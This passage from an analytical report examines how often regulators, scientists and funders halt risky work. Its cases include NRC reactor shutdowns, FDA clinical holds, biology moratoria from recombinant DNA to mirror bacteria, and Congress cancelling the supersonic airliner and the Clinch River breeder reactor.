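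The NRC did not have to show that an accident was likely. One of its officials estimated that an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for had roughly a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. Maine Yankee could restart after ten weeks. By late August the NRC had cleared all the others except Surry 2, which was shut for separate repairs.

The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* lists 25 operating reactors whose designers had used the faulty method. The NRC ordered five of them (20%) to shut down, and the owner of the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina shut them down voluntarily. At most of the others, designers had used the method on only part of the piping. Many of the others never shut down.

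On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a report that control room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators had slept or been inattentive at times for at least five months, and managers either knew or should have known. The legal ground for the order was that the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

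The company then had to convince the NRC that it had changed, which took two years. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Between 1970 and 1987, the NRC issued eight violation notices against the plant and the company paid $485,000 in penalties, about a five-hundredth of the shutdown's cost. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* also found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or the company should do after a shutdown.

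### Clinical holds on drug trials

A company or scientist who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. It objects by imposing a clinical hold, which the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. Under the FDA's regulation, no new participants may receive the drug during a hold on a whole trial. Patients already taking it generally have to stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

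In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days, most often because of how the sponsor made the drug or controlled its quality. More than half of the held applications became active within a year, leaving at most 4.4% of the original 1,410 still on hold. The FDA put a similar share of cancer drugs on hold between 2014 and 2017, 75 out of 956 (7.8%).

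Holds have become more frequent since then. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* reports 380 holds at the drug centre in the 2022 fiscal year, the most in 12 years, although holds on gene and cell therapies had fallen by about half since 2018. Across the agency, holds rose 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16%.

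China's regulator seems to approve a smaller share. According to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China*, it received 1,099 applications for new drug trials in 2020 and approved 80% of them, and it approved 81% the next year. Some of the other applications may have been late or withdrawn rather than refused.

The FDA can also decline to review an incomplete application to sell a drug, much as the NRC did with Oklo. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that the agency declined to review 98 of 2,475 applications, or 4%. The rate was 6.2% for new applications and 1.9% for requests to add a use to an approved drug.

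### Endangered species reviews

A US federal agency must consult a wildlife agency before it builds, funds or permits anything that may affect an endangered species. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles most marine ones. Li, a conservation lawyer, described the procedure to Congress. A formal review is limited to 135 days. If the wildlife agency concludes that a project is likely to threaten a species' survival or destroy its critical habitat, it must suggest alternatives that would not. If there are none, the project's sponsor can ask a special committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", for an exemption.

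In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, Malcom and Li (2015) tested the claim that Fish and Wildlife Service reviews, known as consultations, block development and destroy jobs. They analysed all 88,290 consultations that the agency recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. According to Labroots's (2016) summary, the reviews did not stop or extensively alter any project.

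This result is evidence against one group of critics and for another. In *The Availability of the Best Available Science*, Brandon (2015) discusses the complaint that the law has failed to protect species and puts few meaningful limits on federal agencies. In Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2015), Li asks why the service had "virtually ceased" finding that any project threatened a species' survival.

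In the best-known stop under the Endangered Species Act, the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee in 1978 to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The law's exemption committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam. Congress then exempted it in a 1979 spending bill, and the government finished it that year.

### Ethics boards and trial monitors

Most American research on people, including all drug trials, needs approval from an ethics board before it begins. Researchers must show the board that the risks are reasonable and that participants will give informed consent. The board can also suspend a study later, and the university or hospital hosting the research cannot overrule a refusal. This gives boards strong formal power to stop research, but there is no national count of how often they use it. They more commonly ask for changes, such as a clearer consent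 form, and then approve the study. Board members often work at the institution whose research they review, and commercial boards depend on fees from the companies that submit studies to them.

Large trials often have a separate monitoring board of independent doctors and statisticians. Its members see each treatment group's results during the trial, while patients and their doctors do not know who is getting which treatment. The board can recommend ending the trial if the treatment is harmful, clearly works, or has little chance of showing a benefit. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but it would struggle to justify giving patients a drug that its own independent experts consider dangerous.

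Monitors need strict limits because repeated checks make false positives more likely. If they test a useless drug five times during a trial, and each time accept a result that chance would produce 5% of the time, the risk of at least one false positive is about 14%. Under one common scheme for five checks, monitors accept a success at the first check only if chance would produce such a result no more than about 5 times in a million, and the limit loosens to about 4% by the last check. The trial's designers choose these limits before anyone sees the results. Officials deciding whether to cancel an over-budget weapons program have no comparable rule.

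In 1989 monitors ended part of an American trial of drugs that doctors were already prescribing widely for irregular heartbeats. Of the 730 patients taking one of two drugs in the trial, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. In December 2006 the monitors of a trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. Pfizer immediately abandoned the drug, which it had expected to be one of its most important products.

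A raw count of trials that ended early would greatly exaggerate how often monitors stop trials, because many end early for other reasons. Of 1,017 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003, about a quarter stopped early, most often because too few patients enrolled. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* therefore separates suspensions over a drug's safety or benefit from all others.

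### Why drug regulators halt more often

| Check | Trigger | Who decides | What someone has to show | Stops and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | Application | NRC staff, or a licensing board if contested | Applicant: the plant would be safe | 2 board refusals by 2012, against 133 completed reactors |
| Shutdown orders of 1979 | Design error | NRC | Operator: the pipes would survive an earthquake | 5 of 25 reactors |
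| Clinical hold | Application, or new concerns about a trial | FDA | Applicant: enough evidence that the trial is safe to begin | 125 of 1,410 applications |
| Species review | Federal project that may affect a listed species | Wildlife agency | Agency: the project is likely to threaten survival or critical habitat | 0 of 88,290 reviews |
| Ethics board | Proposed study on people | Board | Researcher: the risks are reasonable | No national count |
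| Trial monitors | Interim results | Sponsor, on the monitors' advice | Monitors: harm, clear success or futility | No general rate |

Drug applicants must supply evidence that their trial is safe, and the FDA can put the trial on hold if information is missing, without proving that the drug would hurt anyone. Wildlife officials have a harder task, because they must conclude that a project is likely to threaten a whole species or its critical habitat, and then look for a way to let the project continue.

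Reactor applicants carry much the same burden as drug companies, but the NRC rarely refuses them. Part of the difference is that a drug trial can start after 30 days if the FDA does not object, so a reviewer with doubts has to impose a hold, which is counted in the statistics. A reactor cannot start until the NRC approves it, so NRC staff can keep asking questions for years without recording a refusal.

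Holds also cause little disruption and are easy to lift. Among publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, the median time to resolve a safety problem was 74 days. A mistaken hold delays one company by a few months, usually before it has built a factory or hired a sales force, whereas a mistaken order to close a reactor could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and raise electricity bills across a region. Blocking an application is also routine for the FDA's drug centre because it handles about 1,500 first applications a year.

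The Fish and Wildlife Service stopped no projects in seven years of species reviews, even though the reviews are numerous, mostly quick and often about small projects. Frequent, easy decisions are therefore not enough by themselves to make a regulator refuse. The burden of proof probably explains much of this. Another reason may be that a wildlife official who objects is obstructing another part of the government, whereas an FDA reviewer is usually dealing with a private company.

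### Deterrence, redesign and withdrawal

A regulator may seldom refuse projects because sponsors drop or repair the worst ones first. In 1964, for example, a California utility gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay days after government staff judged the site unsuitable because of earthquake risk. No licensing board ever refused the plan, so a count of refusals would miss it. A count of shutdown orders would also miss the two Brunswick reactors that shut voluntarily in 1979. Including them raises the halt rate from 20% to 28%.

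The effect on nuclear power as a whole could be much larger. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and new safety rules were making construction slower and more expensive. Nobody can say how many of these reactors would have been completed under a more lenient regulator.

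In his order, Trump blames the NRC for the fact that only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial service. If he is even partly right, the NRC has held back the nuclear industry while refusing almost no one. But long reviews and hourly fees discourage safe designs as well as dangerous ones, so an applicant who gives up because a review costs too much may have proposed a safe reactor.

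Some withdrawals of drug applications are on record. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 applications to test plant-based medicines up to 2020. The FDA's first response to about a quarter of them was a hold or a withdrawal. That is nearly three times the 8.9% rate of holds on new drug applications in general. Plant-based medicines may have more problems, though, so the withdrawals may not explain the whole gap.

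*Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, a published reply to Malcom and Li, objects that their data on species reviews reveal "nothing regarding their economic impacts". If a developer pays to move a road away from a nesting site before consulting anyone, the count of stopped projects will not include that change. Malcom and Li's result limits this objection, because the reviews did not extensively alter any project either. Any major redesign must therefore have happened before the consultation began, or for other reasons.

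Deterrence is also too convenient as a general defence, because a regulator that approves everything can have the same record of no refusals as one that everyone fears.

### Telling a strong check from a rubber stamp

A direct way to test a reviewer is to submit something it should refuse. GAO tested American ethics boards this way in an undercover investigation it described to Congress in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens, then asked three commercial boards to approve a trial of the gel. Two refused. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved the trial and went out of business soon after the test became public.

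A few such tests can reveal a lot. A board that catches 80% of dangerous proposals would approve three in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.8%), so three such approvals would be strong evidence against the board, even if it had an impressive record of refusals in ordinary cases. One approval is weaker evidence, because the same board would approve one dangerous proposal in five.

Researchers compared agencies' assessments of their own projects with the reviewer's assessments in all 24,893 consultations that the National Marine Fisheries Service recorded between 2000 and 2017. The service agreed with the proposing agency 79% of the time about how a project would affect a species. In 71% of the disagreements, or about 15% of all consultations, the proposing agency had underestimated the harm. In 22 cases, the agency expected minimal effects but the service concluded that the project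 would threaten a species' survival.

These figures show that the service regularly finds harm that the sponsors missed or played down, which suggests it is not a rubber stamp. Deterrence seems incomplete, because agencies that fully anticipated the service's objections would not underestimate the harm so often. The figures don't show whether the projects then changed enough to protect the animals. To find out, someone would have to compare the original plans with what the agencies built, and then count the animals.

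Rule changes can also help show whether a review was deterring good projects or dangerous ones. If a review becomes faster and cheaper but its safety standards stay the same, a rush of sound applications would suggest that the old procedure had been deterring good projects. If standards also fall and the new applicants have more accidents, the old review was probably keeping dangerous projects away. The NRC is now shortening its reviews while also proposing to change its radiation rules, and demand for electricity from data centres is giving companies a new reason to build reactors. A surge in applications would therefore be hard to interpret.

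## Moratoria declared by scientists and research funders

Ethics boards and drug regulators judge other people's experiments, but several times since 1974, scientists have called for a halt to work in their own field, or the agencies funding it have done so. Some observers conclude that experts can stop themselves when the danger is serious. Others object that these moratoria were short and narrow, and that work resumed once guidelines had been written.

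### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment because colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

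In April 1974, Berg convened a small group of scientists at MIT at the request of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers to put off experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work could continue. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that July by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, called for the pause to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

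Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". No one inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

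The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out the precautions, which included secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

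In June 1976 NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it funded. Private companies did not have to follow them. NIH began loosening the guidelines in the late 1970s, as researchers found that most recombinant bacteria were less dangerous than they had feared. It later ended its special committee's review of individual experiments. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines altogether.

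The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best evidence that scientists can stop themselves. They acted before any accident, some gave up experiments of their own, and their competitors went along. But they gave up only a few kinds of experiment for a few months, and nearly all expected the field to continue. They also had a selfish reason to stop, since Congress might otherwise have regulated them. The organizers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, so the scientists' agreement is little evidence of whether they could have settled those harder questions.

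### Bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of the two teams that had done such work, agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned a 60-day pause to explain the research and give governments time to discuss it, but the pause lasted a year. Nobody could enforce it, but the signatories ran most of the laboratories able to do the experiments.

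In January 2013 the researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had set terms for allowing it. Laboratories that depended on American funding were supposed to wait for new American rules. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that these arrived the following month.

This case supports scepticism about self-restraint. Both teams published their ferret results during the pause, and both later returned to similar work. The moratorium delayed some follow-up experiments but did not settle whether anyone should do them. It did give governments time to write new rules, which was most of what the researchers had promised.

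### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally exposed its workers to anthrax and sent a dangerous flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a mild one. On October 17 the White House announced that the government would stop giving new money to some gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites the accidents as the reason. The pause covered experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join.

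NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The final number was 21 (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and ten of the 21 projects later received exemptions (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). The pause therefore held back the other 11 projects (52%) for its full length.

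Even those 11 did not necessarily shut down. ASPR's *Research Reviews* describes two flu projects that kept their grants and spent the money on other research, so for them the pause was closer to a restructuring.

Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes a proposal by the research organization EcoHealth Alliance to build hybrid coronaviruses and test whether they could infect animals and human cells. NIH staff flagged the proposal for review, but they and an NIH committee concluded that the pause did not apply.

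The pause would end once the government had a new policy for gain-of-function research. A government advisory board would study the risks and benefits and recommend how to handle such work. The health department issued its framework in December 2017, 38 months into the pause, and NIH resumed funding (*NIH's Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects (2017)*). Scientists still disagreed about whether the most dangerous experiments were worth doing. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some experts welcomed the framework but thought it left important questions open, including how to publish the results responsibly.

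### Four projects in seven years

Under the 2017 framework, a funding agency had to refer a project to a special review group if the work was likely to create or use an especially dangerous enhanced pathogen. By the end of 2024 the group had examined four projects.

Two of the four projects were the flu projects whose money NIH had redirected during the pause. The reviewers approved both with changes, and the funds were released in 2019. The other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, contained experiments that the reviewers found unacceptable as proposed. NIH's infectious disease institute funded the rest of the 2019 project but no part of the 2024 one.

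The reviewers therefore refused experiments in two of the four projects, a halt rate of 50%, or 25% counting only the project that received no money. The earlier pause had already applied to the other two projects. The reviewers were much stricter than most of the regulators in the previous section, but they reviewed only the projects that agencies chose to refer.

The number of projects they could have referred is unknown. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department does not disclose how many of its projects involve these pathogens. A 2023 GAO audit found gaps in the policy that might let such research go without oversight. If 20 projects should have been referred, two refusals would mean a halt rate of 10%.

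### The suspension that began in 2025

The government's broader review policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work.

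In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Staff at its infectious disease institute drew up a list of projects, then removed those they judged not dangerous. A senior NIH official, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and had the full list submitted for suspension, according to a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

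The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted more than 40 suspended awards. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after Trump's deadline. It replaces an approach based on lists of particular pathogens with one based on risk. It bars federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. A new independent body will review borderline projects. Unlike the 2017 review group, it is supposed to confirm that a project falls outside the ban, and cannot approve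 a banned experiment even if the benefits look worthwhile. The flu transmission research approved in 2018 would probably be ineligible for federal funding today.

The government can enforce this policy better than any of the earlier pauses. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might be covered, and the new body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A university that violates the policy can lose its current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. But the ban covers only federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would take a new law.

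According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end when agencies have published guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days to publish the guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes updated after mid-November, shows no NIH guidance and describes the flagged projects as still paused. ASPR has posted no reviews under the new policy.

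Scientists disagree about the policy, partly because its definitions are broad. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

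This suspension is an exception to the pattern sceptics describe, because it led to a ban, not just guidelines. But it is poor evidence that experts can stop themselves, because the White House imposed it and the experts at NIH tried to narrow it.

### Heritable gene editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists developed in 2012, made it much easier to change the DNA of a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015 one group of researchers called for a moratorium on editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. A second group, including Berg and David Baltimore from the 1974 committee, wanted laboratory research to continue but strongly discouraged anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

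That December the organizers of an international summit in Washington took much the same position as the second group. They said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and there was broad public agreement that the particular use was acceptable. They could not enforce this, and they named nobody to decide when the conditions had been met.

In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegally practising medicine, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

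In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, called on governments to adopt a moratorium on heritable editing. They suggested that no country should allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow it if it gave public notice, consulted others, and established broad agreement in its own society. Governments did not adopt the plan, and some leading scientists preferred to work out standards under which editing could eventually begin.

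In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Their members mostly treat patients with edits that are not inherited, so they would give up little and might protect their field from a scandal. That year at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were preparing to develop embryo editing with private money.

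These calls are the clearest failure of voluntary restraint, since a single scientist with a few collaborators was able to defy them. Laws may have done more. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since December 2015 from considering applications for clinical trials that would do this. The restriction is part of a yearly spending law, so Congress has to renew it regularly, as it did with the ban on offshore drilling.

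The calls for a moratorium still had some effect. They made it harder for He Jiankui to defend his experiment as ordinary science, and by the 2025 call no one else was publicly known to have produced a gene-edited baby.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from amino acids of one form and its DNA from sugars of one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has built one, and in 2024 scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade.

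In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that normally limit bacterial populations might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough usable food, it might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who helped write the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

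The scientists wanted the restraint to last unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they proposed no end date. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build mirror life. The scientists did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which could become useful drugs.

The July 2026 American policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, so the warning was partly enforced within about 19 months. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against the research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists were divided over whether to ban it at this stage.

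Mirror bacteria may be the strongest case for self-restraint since 1974. Restraint has been easy so far, because no company sells a product that depends on these bacteria and no laboratory is close to making them.

### What has to happen before work resumes

| Moratorium | Who called it | Who could enforce it | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Committee of biologists | Nobody | Hazards evaluated | 7 months |
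| H5N1 flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Nobody | 60 days, later extended | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | White House | Federal funders | New policy | 38 months |
| Dangerous gain-of-function, 2025 | President Trump | Federal funders | Guidance and a review body | 19 months so far |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Summit organizers | Nobody, except through national laws | Safety and broad public agreement | Broken within 3 years |
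| Heritable editing, 2025 | Three gene therapy organizations | Nobody, except through national laws | Ten years | Not adopted as of the call |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | US funders, since July 2026 | Evidence that it is not extraordinarily dangerous | About 2 years so far |

A short moratorium has not necessarily failed. If scientists stop because they fear a danger and then learn that it is small, they should start again. The sceptics' complaint is more convincing when a pause ends for some other reason. The pause that ended in December 2017 was lifted because the government had written a policy, although the risk of a laboratory-made flu escaping was much the same as before. Officials can always meet a condition like that eventually, because they only have to finish writing the policy.

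Scientists at Asilomar had little direct evidence about the hazards of recombinant DNA, so they ended the pause on most of the work but required strict precautions, which they relaxed as they learned more. That was reasonable because laboratories could probably contain mistakes, but it would be a bad way to learn about mirror bacteria, whose first escape might be impossible to reverse.

Voluntary moratoria also become more likely to fail as more people gain the ability to break them. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of breaking a moratorium in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 33% with 40 laboratories (1 − 0.99^40) and over 99% with 500. This helps explain why a handful of biologists could keep to their agreement in 1974, and why a similar appeal failed after CRISPR had spread to laboratories and clinics worldwide.

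Funders can make unwilling researchers stop, but only if those researchers need their money. The flu scientists of 2014 mostly needed it, but embryo-editing start-ups do not, and a future maker of mirror bacteria might not either. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria therefore have an unusual opportunity to get laws passed before anyone has invested heavily in the work or built a career on it.

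## Technology programs cancelled by the governments that paid for them

Congress has ended several large American technology programs by refusing to fund them for another year. In four well-known cases, from a supersonic airliner in 1971 to a surveillance program in 2003, it did so even though the president wanted the program to continue. No regulator had rejected any of the four. These cases support the hypothesis that funders stop large programs and checking bodies mostly supply the arguments for doing so, but some other cases don't fit it as easily.

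### How a vote on money ends a program

Congress approves money for most research and weapons programs one year at a time, so a project that takes ten years to build needs its funding approved ten times. Losing funding in any one year can end the project, but opponents have difficulty making that happen. If one chamber removes the money and the other keeps it, negotiators from both write a compromise, which often restores most of the funding. Opponents then have to persuade their own chamber to reject the whole compromise bill. If Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds programs at about their previous level.

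Presidents have less control. A 1974 law generally requires the government to spend what Congress has approved, even on programs the president dislikes.

Cancelling also costs money. Most federal contracts let the government end the work for its own convenience, but it then has to cover most of the contractor's costs. It owes much less if it terminates for default, which requires showing that the contractor failed to deliver. The Pentagon cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft for default in 1991, and the contractors sued to have the cancellation treated as a termination for convenience. GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* warned that the government would owe substantially more if it lost. The dispute lasted until 2014.

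Legislators who don't expect a cancellation may not set aside money for one. The airliner contracts required the government to repay the manufacturers' share of the costs if it ended the program or if Congress failed to fund it in time. In 1967 a House committee told officials to spend a planned $54 million reserve for these repayments on the airliner itself, because it thought a cancellation unlikely, according to GAO. GAO's *Comments on Proposed Change in Reserving Funds Sufficient to Pay Termination Costs* raised no legal objection.

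### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced the supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after Pan Am revealed that it had taken options on Concorde, the rival that Britain and France were building. Kennedy limited the government's share to $750 million. Boeing won the competition in 1966 with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but abandoned that design two years later because it was too heavy.

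In 1969 two groups of reviewers advised President Nixon against continuing the supersonic transport program, and he continued it anyway. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) recounts that an official summarized the first group's findings in terms so favourable to the program that Nixon's science adviser complained in public. The group's papers soon appeared in the Congressional Record. The White House withheld the second review, by a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin, until five months after Congress had ended the program.

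Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin had been trying to cut funding for the supersonic airliner since 1963. He lost Senate votes by 54 to 19 in 1967 and 58 to 22 in 1969, but won by 52 to 41 in December 1970. By then the yearly request had tripled to $290 million, the Vietnam War was straining the budget, and environmentalists were warning that the aircraft's exhaust might damage the ozone layer. House and Senate negotiators restored $210 million. After a filibuster in the Senate, Congress agreed to fund the airliner until the end of March 1971 and then vote again.

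On March 18, 1971, the House voted 217 to 203 to end funding for the airliner. It had just begun to publish how each member voted on such amendments. A similar amendment had lost 102 to 86 in May 1970, when the House counted votes without recording names. Bell thinks the change mattered because members could no longer quietly support the airliner while claiming to oppose it.

The Senate agreed, by 51 to 46, to end funding for the S.S.T., but in May the House voted 201 to 195 to resume it, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*. The Senate refused, 58 to 37, and then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

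The U.S. supersonic transport program had cost about $1 billion without producing an aircraft. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, puts the cost of ending it at $97.3 million, plus $58.5 million returned to airlines whose contracts had ruled out refunds. Finishing the two prototypes would have cost between $200 million and $1 billion. Supporters said stopping would waste the money already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that this argument would get stronger as they spent more, and advised them to cut their losses.

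In 1974, Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress and concluded that neither the cost nor the environmental objections alone would have ended the program. Many people did not reply, and those who did relied on memory, but the votes fit his conclusion, since the program had survived objections to its cost for years.

Some supporters tried to continue the project with private money in 1971, but they could not interest airlines, manufacturers or banks. Passengers could already fly on slower jets, including the new Boeing 747. Other countries kept working on supersonic airliners with large subsidies. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* counts 20 Concordes and 17 Soviet Tu-144s. A British editor told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have left the Concorde project years earlier because of cost alone, if not for a treaty with France and the 60,000 jobs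 at stake. NASA and Boeing started work on another supersonic airliner in 1990. Boeing gave up by 1999 because it doubted it could sell one, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

### The Clinch River breeder reactor

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning uranium into plutonium. In 1970 the US government planned to build a demonstration plant on the Clinch River in Tennessee for $400 million, with the nuclear industry paying more than half.

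President Carter tried to end the Clinch River breeder reactor project from 1977, partly because other countries could use plutonium to make bombs, but Congress kept funding it. In The American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, Carter complains of being "compelled to spend" $15 million a month on a plant he considered unnecessary and outdated. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) described a stalemate between the president and Congress. Carter could still slow the project. By 1980, according to GAO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had dispersed the staff it needed to license the plant. GAO also thought it premature to end work on a second kind of breeder.

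President Reagan supported the Clinch River breeder reactor, but in 1982 the House removed its funding and the Senate restored it by only 49 to 48, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982). By September 1983 the project had cost $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) describes a plan to raise $1 billion of this privately, mostly through loans. The League, which opposed the reactor, objected that the government would guarantee the private money and lose so much tax revenue that it would still pay for nearly everything. Industry's own pledge had fallen to 3% of the cost. On October 26 the Senate rejected the plan by 56 to 40, and the project ended.

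The years of stalemate had made the Clinch breeder reactor project more expensive to stop. In 1979 GAO put the remaining cost of ending it at between $152 million and $350 million. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) puts that cost at between $248 million and $422 million, not counting any lawsuits. Even the highest figure was about a sixth of what it would have cost to finish the plant in 1983.

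Ordinary reactors were a good substitute for breeders because uranium had turned out to be plentiful. American research on breeders continued until Congress ended the main program in 1994. France started a much larger breeder, Superphénix, in 1985 and closed it in the late 1990s. Russia still runs two breeders.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

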